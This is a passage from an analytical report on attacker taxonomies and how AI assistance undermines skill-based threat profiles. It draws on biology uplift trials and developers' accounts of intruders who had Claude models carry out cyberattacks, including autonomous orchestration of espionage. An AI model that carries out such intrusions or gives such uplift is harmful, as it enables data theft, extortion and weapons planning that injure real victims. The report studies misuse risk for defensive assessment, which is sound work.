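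The two knowledge columns also don't cover a microbiologist's expertise, even though Duggan and colleagues give chemical and biological terrorism as an example of a malevolent threat. They expected later users to add columns for new kinds of capability, and anyone using the matrix for CBRN misuse would need to add them.

### Eight profiles out of 3,888

Five of the dimensions have three steps and two have four, so there are 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3,888 possible profiles. The matrix contains eight of them, about one in 490.

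Duggan and colleagues justify this with some observations about which scores go together:

- Attackers with more technical personnel necessarily have greater intensity, knowledge and access, because more people create more opportunities.
- Attackers with only "ones" of technical personnel do not have high knowledge, because they can do little information sharing or research and development.
- Nor do they have high intensity, because they are unlikely to sacrifice themselves.
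- Attackers with high knowledge of one kind do not have low knowledge of the other.
- Attackers with high knowledge of either kind have at least medium access, because experts get in more easily and are harder to detect.

They also require the top level to have the highest score on everything and the bottom level the lowest.

The last four observations rule out particular profiles, so we can count those that remain. For an attacker with "ones" of personnel, two intensity scores, four pairs of knowledge scores and three access scores remain, which makes 24 combinations. Each of the three larger sizes allows three intensity scores and 18 combinations of knowledge and access, which makes 54. The total is 24 + 3 × 54 = 186. Stealth and time can take any of their 12 combinations, so 186 × 12 = 2,232 profiles remain. The explicit bans therefore remove fewer than half of the 3,888 profiles. Most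 of the reduction to eight comes from the claim about personnel and the choice of well-spaced examples.

The claim about personnel cannot be literally true in the matrix. Personnel has four steps, while intensity, knowledge and access have three, so they cannot all rise every time personnel does. The weaker claim that larger groups never score lower is also false. Level 7 has "tens" of personnel and low knowledge of both kinds, while Level 6 has "ones" and medium knowledge. Level 2 has more people than Level 4 but less cyber knowledge.

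Duggan and colleagues rule out high knowledge in very small groups partly by definition. To score high, a group must have expert proficiency and be capable of running both a training programme and a research and development programme. A programmer working alone would probably fail that test, however expert. They also rule out high intensity in very small groups, but this is a claim about how people behave, and they cite no data for it. Terrorism researchers have studied lone attackers who were willing to die, so that claim is a weak basis for leaving such people out.

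All this is in tension with another statement in the same report, that there are "no inherent dependencies" between any two attributes. The two are partly compatible, since knowledge and staff numbers could be separate properties that usually rise together, as height and weight do. But "necessarily" is a much stronger claim than that. An assessor who wants to know what happens when a model raises only one score needs the separate dimensions and can do little with eight fixed rows.

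Duggan and colleagues expected that some attackers would not fit any profile exactly, so an analyst is supposed to choose the most similar one. Neighbouring profiles differ on at least three dimensions, which is meant to prevent an attacker from being equally close to two of them. They don't define similarity, but the obvious method is to count matching scores, and this easily produces ties. For example, a beginner who works alone for a week or two with medium intensity and stealth, and low knowledge and access, matches Levels 7 and 8 on five dimensions each.

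The result is worse for a lone computer expert. Suppose the expert has months to years available, high cyber knowledge, and medium scores for intensity, stealth, kinetic knowledge and access. That profile matches Levels 3, 4 and 6 on four dimensions each, although Level 3 describes a network of technical teams and Level 6 a handful of people at most. The scheme's rules may exclude the lone expert, but then the method depends on those rules being right.

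### Expertise from outside the group

Two of Sandia's rules determine how using an AI model affects an attacker's score. The first excludes from the knowledge score any proficiency "found or purchased outside the threat organization". A group that hires a consultant to explain a control system therefore doesn't score higher on knowledge, and the same presumably applies to a group that subscribes to an AI model for advice.

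Learning may be an exception, since knowledge on Sandia's scale includes the ability to acquire training. If someone studied with a model for a year and could then work without it, the new proficiency would be their own and would count. Someone who followed the model's instructions step by step would gain nothing on the scale, even if both people carried out the same attack. An uplift trial in which participants can use the model throughout does not distinguish learning from following instructions.

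The second rule concerns what Duggan and colleagues call *multipliers*, properties that can strengthen an attacker but "do not affect the threat's profile level". They list three:

- *Funding* can improve knowledge or access, but it may reduce stealth, because buying help outside the group makes it easier to detect. Analysts had long used funding to measure capability. Duggan and colleagues demoted it because the value of money changes over time and is hard to translate into capability.
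- *Assets* are equipment, tools and materials. A group with a well-equipped laboratory therefore has the same level as one that is identical in every other way but has no laboratory.
- *Technology* is whatever technology the attacker can use or target. They describe it mainly as a limit, since fast-changing technology demands current knowledge and quick work.

The reasoning is not entirely consistent. If funding can improve an attacker's knowledge, enough of it should raise the knowledge score from low to medium. That score is part of the profile, yet the level is not supposed to change. The scheme also excludes purchased expertise, which makes it even harder to see how funding improves knowledge, unless the money pays for members' training.

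The multiplier rule is reasonable for the matrix's original purpose, because a power company cannot redesign its defences whenever a group receives a donation. But under this rule an attacker has the same level before and after getting an AI model, so the level cannot measure uplift.

Ignoring both rules would not solve the problem. Suppose an assessor starts with a Level 8 attacker, counts the model's help as the attacker's own knowledge, and raises the scores for knowledge of computers and of physical systems from low to high. The attacker still matches Level 8 on the other five dimensions and matches no other level on more than two, so the weakest profile is still the closest match despite the attacker's expert knowledge.

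The idea of a multiplier is more useful than the rule attached to it. An assessor could describe the attacker without the AI model, list the model as a separate item, and then estimate which scores it changes and by how much. Sandia's *Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012) restates the matrix and adds that each multiplier "can be quantified", but gives no scale for doing so.

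### How Sandia tested the matrix

Duggan and colleagues say that the matrix is based on professional judgement, not quantitative data. They drew on published papers, newspaper reports and databases of terrorist attacks and organisations. They report that earlier versions of the matrix were checked against a wider range of material.

Duggan and colleagues offer two pieces of validation. One comes from another Sandia team, which was using the matrix to study attacks on cargo shipments. That team drew *attack trees*, diagrams of the steps an attacker must complete to reach a goal, and needed a standard way to describe what different attackers could do. Duggan and colleagues report that the team's analysis found the dimensions complete and mutually independent. This may show that the definitions don't overlap, but it can't also show that large groups necessarily know more than small ones, because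 then the dimensions would be dependent.

The other piece is a set of short case studies, including one on Estonia. In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots and at least two months of cyberattacks followed, with traffic overwhelming the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers. Duggan and colleagues inferred high intensity from how long the attacks lasted, and high stealth from their success against many well-protected targets. They estimated that the attacker had at least "tens of tens" of technical personnel, and concluded that it could belong to Levels 1 to 3.

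Many of the attacks, however, came from ordinary computers, partly because someone had anonymously posted instructions on Russian-language websites. Duggan and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a single organisation, and that separate attackers would each need a new analysis. Inferring capability from effects can therefore make a crowd of weak attackers with good instructions look like one strong attacker. A widely available AI model could give the same instructions to many people who have never met.

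The mid-level case is Joseph Konopka, known as "Dr Chaos", who pleaded guilty to six federal felonies in 2002. Konopka recruited followers in an internet chat room, and investigators believed the group had vandalised power substations, damaged communication equipment and set fires. Damage estimates ranged from $2.5 million to $3 million. Duggan and colleagues suggest Level 6 for Konopka, with medium intensity and at least medium knowledge of both kinds. Their examples at the bottom of the scale include gunfire that disabled two towers on an Oregon power line for eight hours and required about $10,000 in repairs.

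These cases show that an analyst can find a plausible row for a known attack, but they don't test whether two analysts would choose the same row, or whether anyone could have assigned it beforehand. Mateski and colleagues tried to make the inference more systematic with a list of questions about an incident. Altered event logs, for example, bear on the attacker's stealth, and malicious software that no antivirus product recognises bears on personnel and cyber knowledge. But an assessor testing an unreleased model has no incident to apply the questions to.

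### Intel's library of characters

Intel's security staff wanted descriptions of attackers that their colleagues could recognise. They found that people used "hacker" for almost anyone who broke into a computer, and that risk assessments stalled while participants worked out again what such words meant. In *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007), the company published a set of standard characters, including the government spy, the mobster and the disgruntled employee. The text gives the total as 22, but both tables list 21.

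Each character has its own combination of values on eight attributes:

| Attribute | Options |
|---|---|
| Intent | Hostile or non-hostile |
| Access | Internal or external |
| Outcome | Theft, business advantage, damage, embarrassment or technical advantage |
| Limits | Code of conduct, law, minor law-breaking or major law-breaking |
| Resources | Individual, club, contest, team, organisation or government |
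| Skill | None, minimal, operational or adept |
| Objective | Copy, destroy, injure, take or don't care |
| Visibility | Overt, covert, clandestine or don't care |

If each character had only one value per attribute, these options would allow 38,400 combinations, but some characters have more than one outcome or objective, so the true number is larger. Casey did not try to cover them all, because considering, for example, internal spies with dozens of combinations of money and skill could add days or weeks to an assessment. In one Intel project, using the library cut the time needed by an estimated 30 per cent, mostly by avoiding arguments over definitions.

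Like Duggan and colleagues, Casey linked skill to the size of the group, but by a different rule. A team must be at least "operational", meaning that it can create new attacks in a narrow area, and a company or government must be "adept". An individual can have any level of skill. The rule allows 13 of the 24 pairs of resources and skill. Analysts therefore cannot describe an unskilled government, but they can describe an adept individual, whom Sandia's rules exclude.

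This suits AI misuse better. If a model raised someone's skill from none to adept and left them working alone, an assessor could record both the starting point and the result without breaking a rule. The assessor would still have to decide whether skill supplied by the model counts, because Casey defines skill as the expertise an agent "typically possesses".

Casey strongly recommends that risk managers choose attributes first and look at the characters' names afterwards, because people have preconceptions about them. Mateski and colleagues make a similar complaint about labels such as "script kiddie" and "cyber terrorist". A developer that wants to know who might misuse a model could likewise first ask what the harmful task still requires of a person once the model has helped, and then ask what sort of person meets those requirements.

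Intel's library includes three non-hostile characters, such as the untrained employee, because careless people also damage information systems. These characters are less relevant to AI misuse, which is deliberate.

### Why Intel added motivation

The 2007 attributes cover what an attacker wants to achieve but not why. Intel's team left motivation out because they believed that defences would be the same whether the attacker wanted fame or money. *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015) explains that they changed their minds after using the library in risk assessments. Motive affects which targets an attacker chooses. A mobster mostly steals things that are easy to turn into cash, while someone who wants notoriety ignores targets that nobody would notice. Motive also affects persistence. A spy who believes in a cause may work quietly for years, whereas a vandal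 soon gets bored. Sometimes a defender can address the motive directly, for instance by offering a disgruntled employee counselling.

The team started with four motives and hoped to give each character one. They ended up with ten: accidental, coercion, disgruntlement, dominance, ideology, notoriety, organisational gain, personal financial gain, personal satisfaction and unpredictable. They also had to separate an organisation's motive from the individual attacker's. A government cyberwarrior's organisation wants dominance, while the cyberwarrior may act from ideology, for the salary or for the satisfaction of the work. Casey suggests that earlier attempts to predict attacks from motives may have failed because they looked only at the organisation.

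AI developers' thresholds leave out motive for much the same reason that Intel first did. But Intel's team needed motives to predict which assets people would go after and how long they would keep trying. Estimating how likely a misuse is requires the same kind of prediction.

Casey, Koeberl and Vishik, in *Defining Threat Agents*, complain that most studies of computer security analyse assets and vulnerabilities but not attackers. They also describe attackers' motives as mostly economic, which may be generally true of attacks on companies but would be a poor starting point for assessing the threat of biological weapons.

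### Cyber Prep and attackers with mixed scores

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, designed Cyber Prep to help organisations match their defences to their attackers. The original version, in Bodeau, Graubart and Greene's *Improving Cyber Security and Mission Assurance via Cyber Preparedness (Cyber Prep) Levels* (2009), has five levels of threat, from vandalism to warfare. It lists terrorists among the typical actors at three levels, from plain "terrorists" at Level 2 to very sophisticated groups at Level 5, so an assessor can infer little about capability from the label alone.

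Cyber Prep considers an attacker's capability, intent and targeting, meaning how narrowly and persistently the attacker goes after a particular organisation. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which US federal agencies use, has the same three characteristics. In *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, Bodeau, Fabius and Graubart note that many adversaries show a mixture of levels across the three. They leave each organisation to decide how to treat such an attacker and expect the answer to depend on its attitude to advanced threats, so two organisations could reasonably give the same attacker different levels.

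Mateski and colleagues compare this method with Sandia's matrix. They note that one of the Cyber Prep examples is an adversary with high capability but low intent and targeting, and acknowledge that none of their own eight levels has this combination. They defend the short list mainly on practical grounds, since an analyst only has to find the closest of eight profiles, which is much easier than searching a large space and probably adequate in most cases. More levels could be added if necessary. They also suggest that supporters of the matrix could argue that capability and intent are correlated, but concede that Cyber Prep allows more detailed descriptions.

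This is a good defence for a programme that would assess a large number of civilian agencies every year and wanted consistent results from different analysts. Losing a little detail in each assessment was acceptable because it made the assessments comparable. AI misuse assessment often depends on that detail. A model could greatly help a violent sect that cannot grow a virus, but would hardly change the threat from a virologist with no wish to harm anyone. An assessor who rounded both to a middle level would miss the most important difference between them.

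In 2016 MITRE replaced the method with a second version, Graubart and Bodeau's *Cyber Prep 2.0*, which describes attackers by intent, scope, timeframe and capabilities, and sorts them into five classes mainly by their goals. The lowest class, "cyber vandalism", covers people who seek attention or commit small-scale fraud, and the highest covers those who seek geopolitical advantage by disrupting a whole sector or nation.

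The new version treats purchases differently from how Sandia's matrix does. The capabilities it lists for the two lowest classes include purchased malware, purchased networks of hijacked computers, and purchased or stolen passwords. It counts anything an attacker can get and use as a capability, whoever made it, so a rented AI model would count too.

Graubart and Bodeau describe advanced adversaries as those who learn and adapt, and they don't think buying good tools is enough to make someone advanced. What they call conventional adversaries can buy sophisticated tools in malware markets, but their strategies stay fairly static, and good standard practice can largely deal with them. This distinction is useful and held up well while tools were fixed programs, but it becomes harder to apply if a tool can detect that an attack has failed and suggest another.

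MITRE's *Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018) later surveyed many such schemes for the Department of Homeland Security, including Cyber Prep, Intel's library and STIX. It found none sufficient for the department's work on protecting financial firms, and put together another. Misuse assessors should probably expect to do the same, since assessing AI misuse is further from the original schemes' purpose than protecting financial firms is.

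### The STIX vocabularies

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) lets organisations exchange reports about attacks in a form that computers can read. The standards body OASIS approved version 2.1 in June 2021 (*STIX V2.1 and TAXII V2.1 OASIS Standards are published*, 2021). Because software from different companies has to process the reports, the standard includes lists of suggested terms, called vocabularies. An early draft, OASIS's *STIX2.0 Draft1 Objects*, has separate vocabularies for motivation, objective, resource level and sophistication, so an analyst can record a sophisticated attacker with few resources without having to find a profile that contains both.

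Intel's library was one candidate source for these terms. In July 2016 Casey sent the library and the ten motivations to the STIX working group and proposed that the group draw on them. Casey wrote in *Threat actor classification info for today's meeting* (2016) that the library by then had 23 characters and that its users included the Department of Homeland Security. The lowest grade of sophistication in STIX closely resembles Intel's lowest grade of skill. Both describe a person of average ability who can commit random acts of disruption but cannot carry out a targeted attack.

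The current text, with corrections from OASIS (2025), has seven grades of sophistication:

| Grade | Flaws the attacker uses | What the attacker contributes |
|---|---|---|
| None | No targeted attacks | Runs tools without understanding them |
| Minimal | Known | Runs other people's tools and follows their plan |
| Intermediate | Known | Plans the attack, using other people's tools with small changes |
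| Advanced | Known | Plans the attack and makes the tools |
| Expert | Known and unknown | Makes tools from scratch |
| Innovator | Known and unknown | Discovers flaws and invents new kinds of attack |
| Strategic | Created | Tampers with products during design, manufacture or supply |

The top two grades of the sophistication scale also reflect money, staff and state backing, even though a separate vocabulary covers resources. OASIS describes innovators as typically well-funded professionals who work in teams, and strategic attackers as state actors. The strategic grade also closely follows the Defense Science Board's account of states that create flaws in commercial products.

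The lower grades are more useful for AI misuse because they specify which parts of the work an attacker leaves to others. A minimal attacker relies on other people for the tools, the means of delivery and the plan. An intermediate attacker can plan, and an advanced one can also write the tools but still needs someone else to find the flaws. OASIS had human suppliers in mind, but a model could do any of these jobs. The attacker's grade would then be ambiguous, as is the Defense Science Board tier of a beginner who uses such a model.

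An assessor could avoid that ambiguity by not assigning a grade and asking only who finds the flaw, who makes the tool and who plans the attack, once for the person working alone and once for the person using the model.

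## Skill and knowledge when a model can supply expertise

AI developers describe attackers by skill more often than by anything else, usually as a novice or as someone with a basic technical education. Most older schemes treat skill as something the attacker brings to the attack, and Sandia's matrix omits expertise from outside the group. But if a model can write the code or explain the laboratory procedure, a skill level describes only what the attacker can do without the model, and the attack may be well beyond that.

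How far a model can take someone beyond their own skill depends on the task, the model and the person. Most of the published uplift trials concern biology. For cyberattacks, the best evidence comes from cases where a model's developer could afterwards read real intruders' conversations with it.

### What novices gained at a computer

The first trials found no statistically significant improvement over the internet alone, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students, and RAND ran a smaller exercise in planning a biological attack with models from 2023.

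Models from the first half of 2025 helped much more. The fourfold gain in novices' accuracy that Zhang's survey mentions comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and the models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

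Forty-seven of the 57 participants had a technical background and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each to work with or without models, typically on a single long task. The other ten, who had studied subjects such as English and philosophy, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. The results for six of the eight sets of tasks therefore come from ten people, however many questions each answered.

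The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without models to just over 17 per cent with them, so they were roughly three and a half times as accurate but still usually wrong. The questions were hard for everyone. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5 per cent without models and 28 per cent with them, while experts without models scored 22 per cent. Novices with models beat these experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the study did not test experts with models.

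Models working alone often scored even higher than novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself, while novices with models scored 25 per cent, so the novices evidently did not get everything the models could offer. The novices also judged their own answers poorly. Those with models who said they were completely confident scored about 45 per cent on average.

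Models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 58 per cent without them and 53 per cent with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key research paper. The result is shaky, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If their explanation is right, much of the help models gave elsewhere was in finding the relevant literature, which a knowledgeable friend could also have done.

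In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and Nemesys Insights recruited 527 people with minimal training to write whole plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some participants used an unnamed, unreleased model and others used a search engine. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which tool had been used. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans that participants revised.

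Only the radiological plans met that standard. Yet the specialists rated 69 per cent of the model-assisted chemical plans as expert-level instruction, compared with 68 per cent of the radiological plans, 26 per cent of the nuclear plans and 19 per cent of the biological plans. An assessor who looked only at the quality of instruction would have expected the chemical and radiological results to match. Amazon later added safeguards, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so all the scores are specialists' guesses about what would have worked.

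### What novices gained in a laboratory

METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 o3 had outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew then whether a beginner could use the model's expertise to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this so far, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts between June and August 2025.

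Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' practice in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were from the biological sciences. They had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them safety but no techniques, and gave them goals without instructions. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The models, which included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. GPT-5 was added in August.

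The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed all three (5.2 per cent of that group), as did five people without models (6.6 per cent).

The models may still have helped. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, calls this a positive trend, which seems fair.

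The trial was also too small for its main measure. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and about 40 per cent of the model group to finish. They calculate that, with so few finishers, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing.

A gain on one task also produces a smaller gain in completion of a whole sequence. People with models succeeded at cell culture 1.25 times as often as those without. If the tasks were independent and nothing else had changed, that would have raised completion of the whole sequence from 6.6 to about 8.2 per cent, or roughly one more person in 76. A written test would have shown the same improvement in full.

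### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

The usual explanation for the gap between the two kinds of trial is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people acquire by doing something and find hard to write down. Some of the laboratory evidence fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see the models as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that they were missing out.

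But the cell culture result doesn't fit as well. Experts expected this task to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it anyway. Far fewer participants succeeded at a task that includes a lot of planning at a computer.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, re-examined that task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Before doing anything by hand, participants had to pick the right materials from a supplied list and choose a method for combining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having picked correctly because they had requested the right items, though many had requested other items too. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found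 that only 29 had used the right materials with the right method in their final attempt.

Twelve people in the model group completed the task, which is 21 per cent of the 56 and 41 per cent of the 29. The first figure suggests that poor manual skill was the main obstacle, but the second suggests that many of the others failed because they were trying to do the wrong thing. The second figure is an upper estimate of what hands-on skill allowed, since the 29 may have been more careful in general. Still, the models had often given wrong advice at a step that needed no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find more uplift, because they found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

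Hong and colleagues had already suggested another reason why written tests overstate what novices can do, which is that experts write the questions in technical language. A participant in a trial like that of Zhang and colleagues therefore starts with a well-formed question that a specialist has already isolated. In the laboratory, novices had to notice that something had gone wrong, work out what to ask, and recognise a bad answer. Forty per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Heavier use didn't predict success in cell culture, so simply asking more often isn't the remedy.

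In an attacker taxonomy, "skill" covers several abilities that a model supplies to very different degrees. Mid-2025 models supplied a lot of factual knowledge but much less of the judgement needed to frame a problem and reject a wrong answer, and they could only advise on manual work. A single grade from "none" to "adept" doesn't show which of these an attacker lacks. A careful technician who knows little theory and a theoretician with no laboratory experience could both deserve a middling grade, but the mid-2025 models would probably have helped the technician more.

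Gupta and colleagues drew another division in the attack plans they collected, scoring scientific content separately from operational content, such as avoiding the police. In the chemical plans, the model produced no scientific uplift, but it improved the operational content when participants revised a plan, almost enough to count as material uplift. For nuclear smuggling they set no minimum education, because no university course teaches the illicit acquisition of nuclear material, so even a doctorate in physics would not show that someone had the relevant ability.

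### Intruders who left the work to a model

Cyberattacks involve little manual work, so a model can do far more of the job. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) includes a case of extortion carried out with Claude Code, a tool that lets the company's Claude models run commands as well as write them. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* puts the number of targets at 17 or more organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. Another case in Anthropic's report, headed "No-code malware", concerns the sale of AI-generated ransomware to other criminals. Criminals could already buy cheap ready-made attack kits, which the Defense Science Board described in 2013, but it is new for the seller to rely on a model to make the product.

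Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) goes further and states that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, and the cyberattacks among them involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but not the company's strongest. One attacker, apparently a lone French-speaking activist, targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026 and used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw. In a separate intrusion, the same person took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. On the STIX scale of sophistication, using an unknown flaw would suggest at least the "expert" grade.

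However, Anthropic doesn't show that the activist was a beginner. Someone who builds a custom scanning tool and sets up several AI agents to divide the work probably knew something about computers beforehand. The same caution applies to a group of Chinese-speaking operators who targeted about fifty organisations and found several unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of them were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations.

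The best evidence that some attackers lack knowledge concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. Anthropic says that such operators often may not understand the systems they break into and leave the specifics to the model. One breach went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Yet one of the affiliates left details of their own servers and accounts exposed, so the model had not made up for every gap in skill.

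All these cases come from Anthropic, which picked them as its most notable. They show that a person can now carry out such an attack with a model's help, but they don't measure uplift. Without a control group, nobody knows what the same people would have achieved in the same months without Claude.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, so differences in skill account for roughly 8 per cent of the variation (0.28 squared). ITPro reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

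The score measures how worrying an account's activity is, and Guru and colleagues say that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A novice and a professional who both ask for help inside a victim's network could score alike even if only the professional succeeds, so the scores don't show that skill has stopped mattering. The sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. If the most skilled attackers hide better, their absence would weaken any correlation between skill and the score.

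Guru and colleagues think high-risk attackers are now separated from low-risk ones by "orchestration", which means combining a model with other software so that the model carries out the stages of an attack one after another. Their example is a 2025 espionage campaign that received the maximum score of 100. The campaign used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, but its operators had built a system in which Claude did most of the work autonomously.

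Building such a system is a skill that none of the older taxonomies lists. The skill may not stay scarce for long. Anthropic noted in September 2026 that anyone can download programs that reproduce much of the same arrangement. An assessor who added a column for orchestration would face the same problem as with technical knowledge, because software could supply part of the skill.

### Does a skill level still predict anything?

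Some researchers expect skill to remain the best predictor of who succeeds, because skilled people also gain more from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. An article from the University of Cambridge makes a related point about "absorptive capacity", the ability to take in and use new knowledge. It also describes the move from design to physical testing as a major obstacle.

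The opposing view is that the levels lose their meaning as models improve. On the computer-based tests, models alone often beat novices with models, so the novices' input often made the results worse. If the best strategy is to copy the model's answer, experts and novices who do so will perform equally well. And if newer models can handle vague questions, as Rodriguez and colleagues found, the ability to ask precise ones matters less.

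People disagree partly because they mean different things by gaining "more". Suppose a model multiplies everyone's odds of success by four. A novice's chance of success would rise from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, and an expert's from 50 per cent to 80 per cent. Both sides could cite this result, because the novice's chance nearly quadruples while the expert's rises by 30 percentage points. The expert would still be about twenty times as likely as the novice to succeed.

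Few studies directly compare experts and novices using the same model. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale with GPT-4, and students' rose by 0.25. This difference supports the view that skilled users gain more, but neither increase was statistically significant. GPT-4 is also far behind current models.

The Active Site trial provides weaker evidence. Prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much models helped with cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyse. But the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' relevant practice, so this compares beginners with near-beginners. Participants who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture. This association was about as strong with models as without, although it was statistically significant only in the group that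 had the internet but no models. Models therefore probably did not remove the advantage of general ability.

In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain that biosecurity researchers used to think of chatbots as making novices more capable and of specialised biological models as extending what experts could do. Righetti and colleagues argue that coding agents, which write and run software for the user, could help people modify or build the specialised tools. That would weaken the assumption that only experts can use these tools.

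The 80,000 Hours podcast interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange has a section titled "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". His examples include AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria and work better than any known natural ones. Trained scientists made and tested these viruses, so they are evidence about the most that skilled people can do with AI. No large laboratory trial has compared experienced biologists working with and without models, which is the evidence most needed to assess the argument.

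On present evidence, the claim that skill levels are losing their meaning is much stronger for work done entirely on a computer than for laboratory work. A person's unaided ability is already a poor guide to what they can attempt on a computer, and it will probably become less reliable. Skill still looks informative in the laboratory, though the best trial used models from mid-2025, and some of the failures it recorded came from bad advice that newer models may not give.

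### Which novice, and which model

Trial results are hard to compare with developers' thresholds because "novice" means something different in each.

| Trial | Who counted as a novice | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | People with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, by their own account | First half of 2025 |
| Hong and colleagues | People with at most two weeks' practice in the relevant laboratory techniques | June to August 2025 |
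| Gupta and colleagues | People with at least one relevant university-level course but no completed degree in the field (no minimum for nuclear) | One unreleased model; results published in July 2026 |

Amazon's biological trial excluded anyone with a biology degree, so its finding of no material uplift does not cover everyone described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds.

Gupta and colleagues left out people with no training because they could not act on the model's guidance. That is plausible for laboratory work but less so for cyberattacks, where the model can carry out the steps itself. They left out more skilled people partly because existing expertise would inflate the measured effect. This reason is weak because random assignment would balance that expertise between the two groups. Their other reason is that safety frameworks focus mainly on people who could not otherwise pose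 a threat, which is true of the thresholds about novices but not of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. A trial of undergraduates can't show whether a model would fill the role of a rare specialist whom an expert team lacks.

An assessor can still include skill in an attacker profile, but a single skill level is not specific enough. The profile should record what the person knows, what they can do by hand and whether they can tell good advice from bad. Any entry on what the person can do with a model's help should name the model, because the entry will go out of date. In the Active Site trial, people who asked a mid-2025 model to choose materials often got the wrong answer, but they might well get the right one from a 2026 model.

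## People, money, time and infrastructure

Even a skilled attacker needs labor, money, time and equipment. These are easier to measure than skill, and the Defense Science Board, Sandia and RAND all give figures for some of them.

An attacker profile records how much of each resource the attacker has. Access to an AI model mostly changes how much an attack requires, not how much the attacker has. Someone with $1,000 and two free weeks has about the same money and time after subscribing to a model, but may be able to do what used to take a team. An assessor can therefore draw outdated conclusions from a profile whose figures are still correct.

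### Staff hours

Breaking into a network takes a lot of work, including mapping the target's systems, looking for flaws, trying stolen passwords and reading through the results. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) assumes a technically sophisticated criminal limited mainly by human labour. An AI model that does this work removes most of that limit.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the most detailed public case, a campaign from September 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a well-resourced Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

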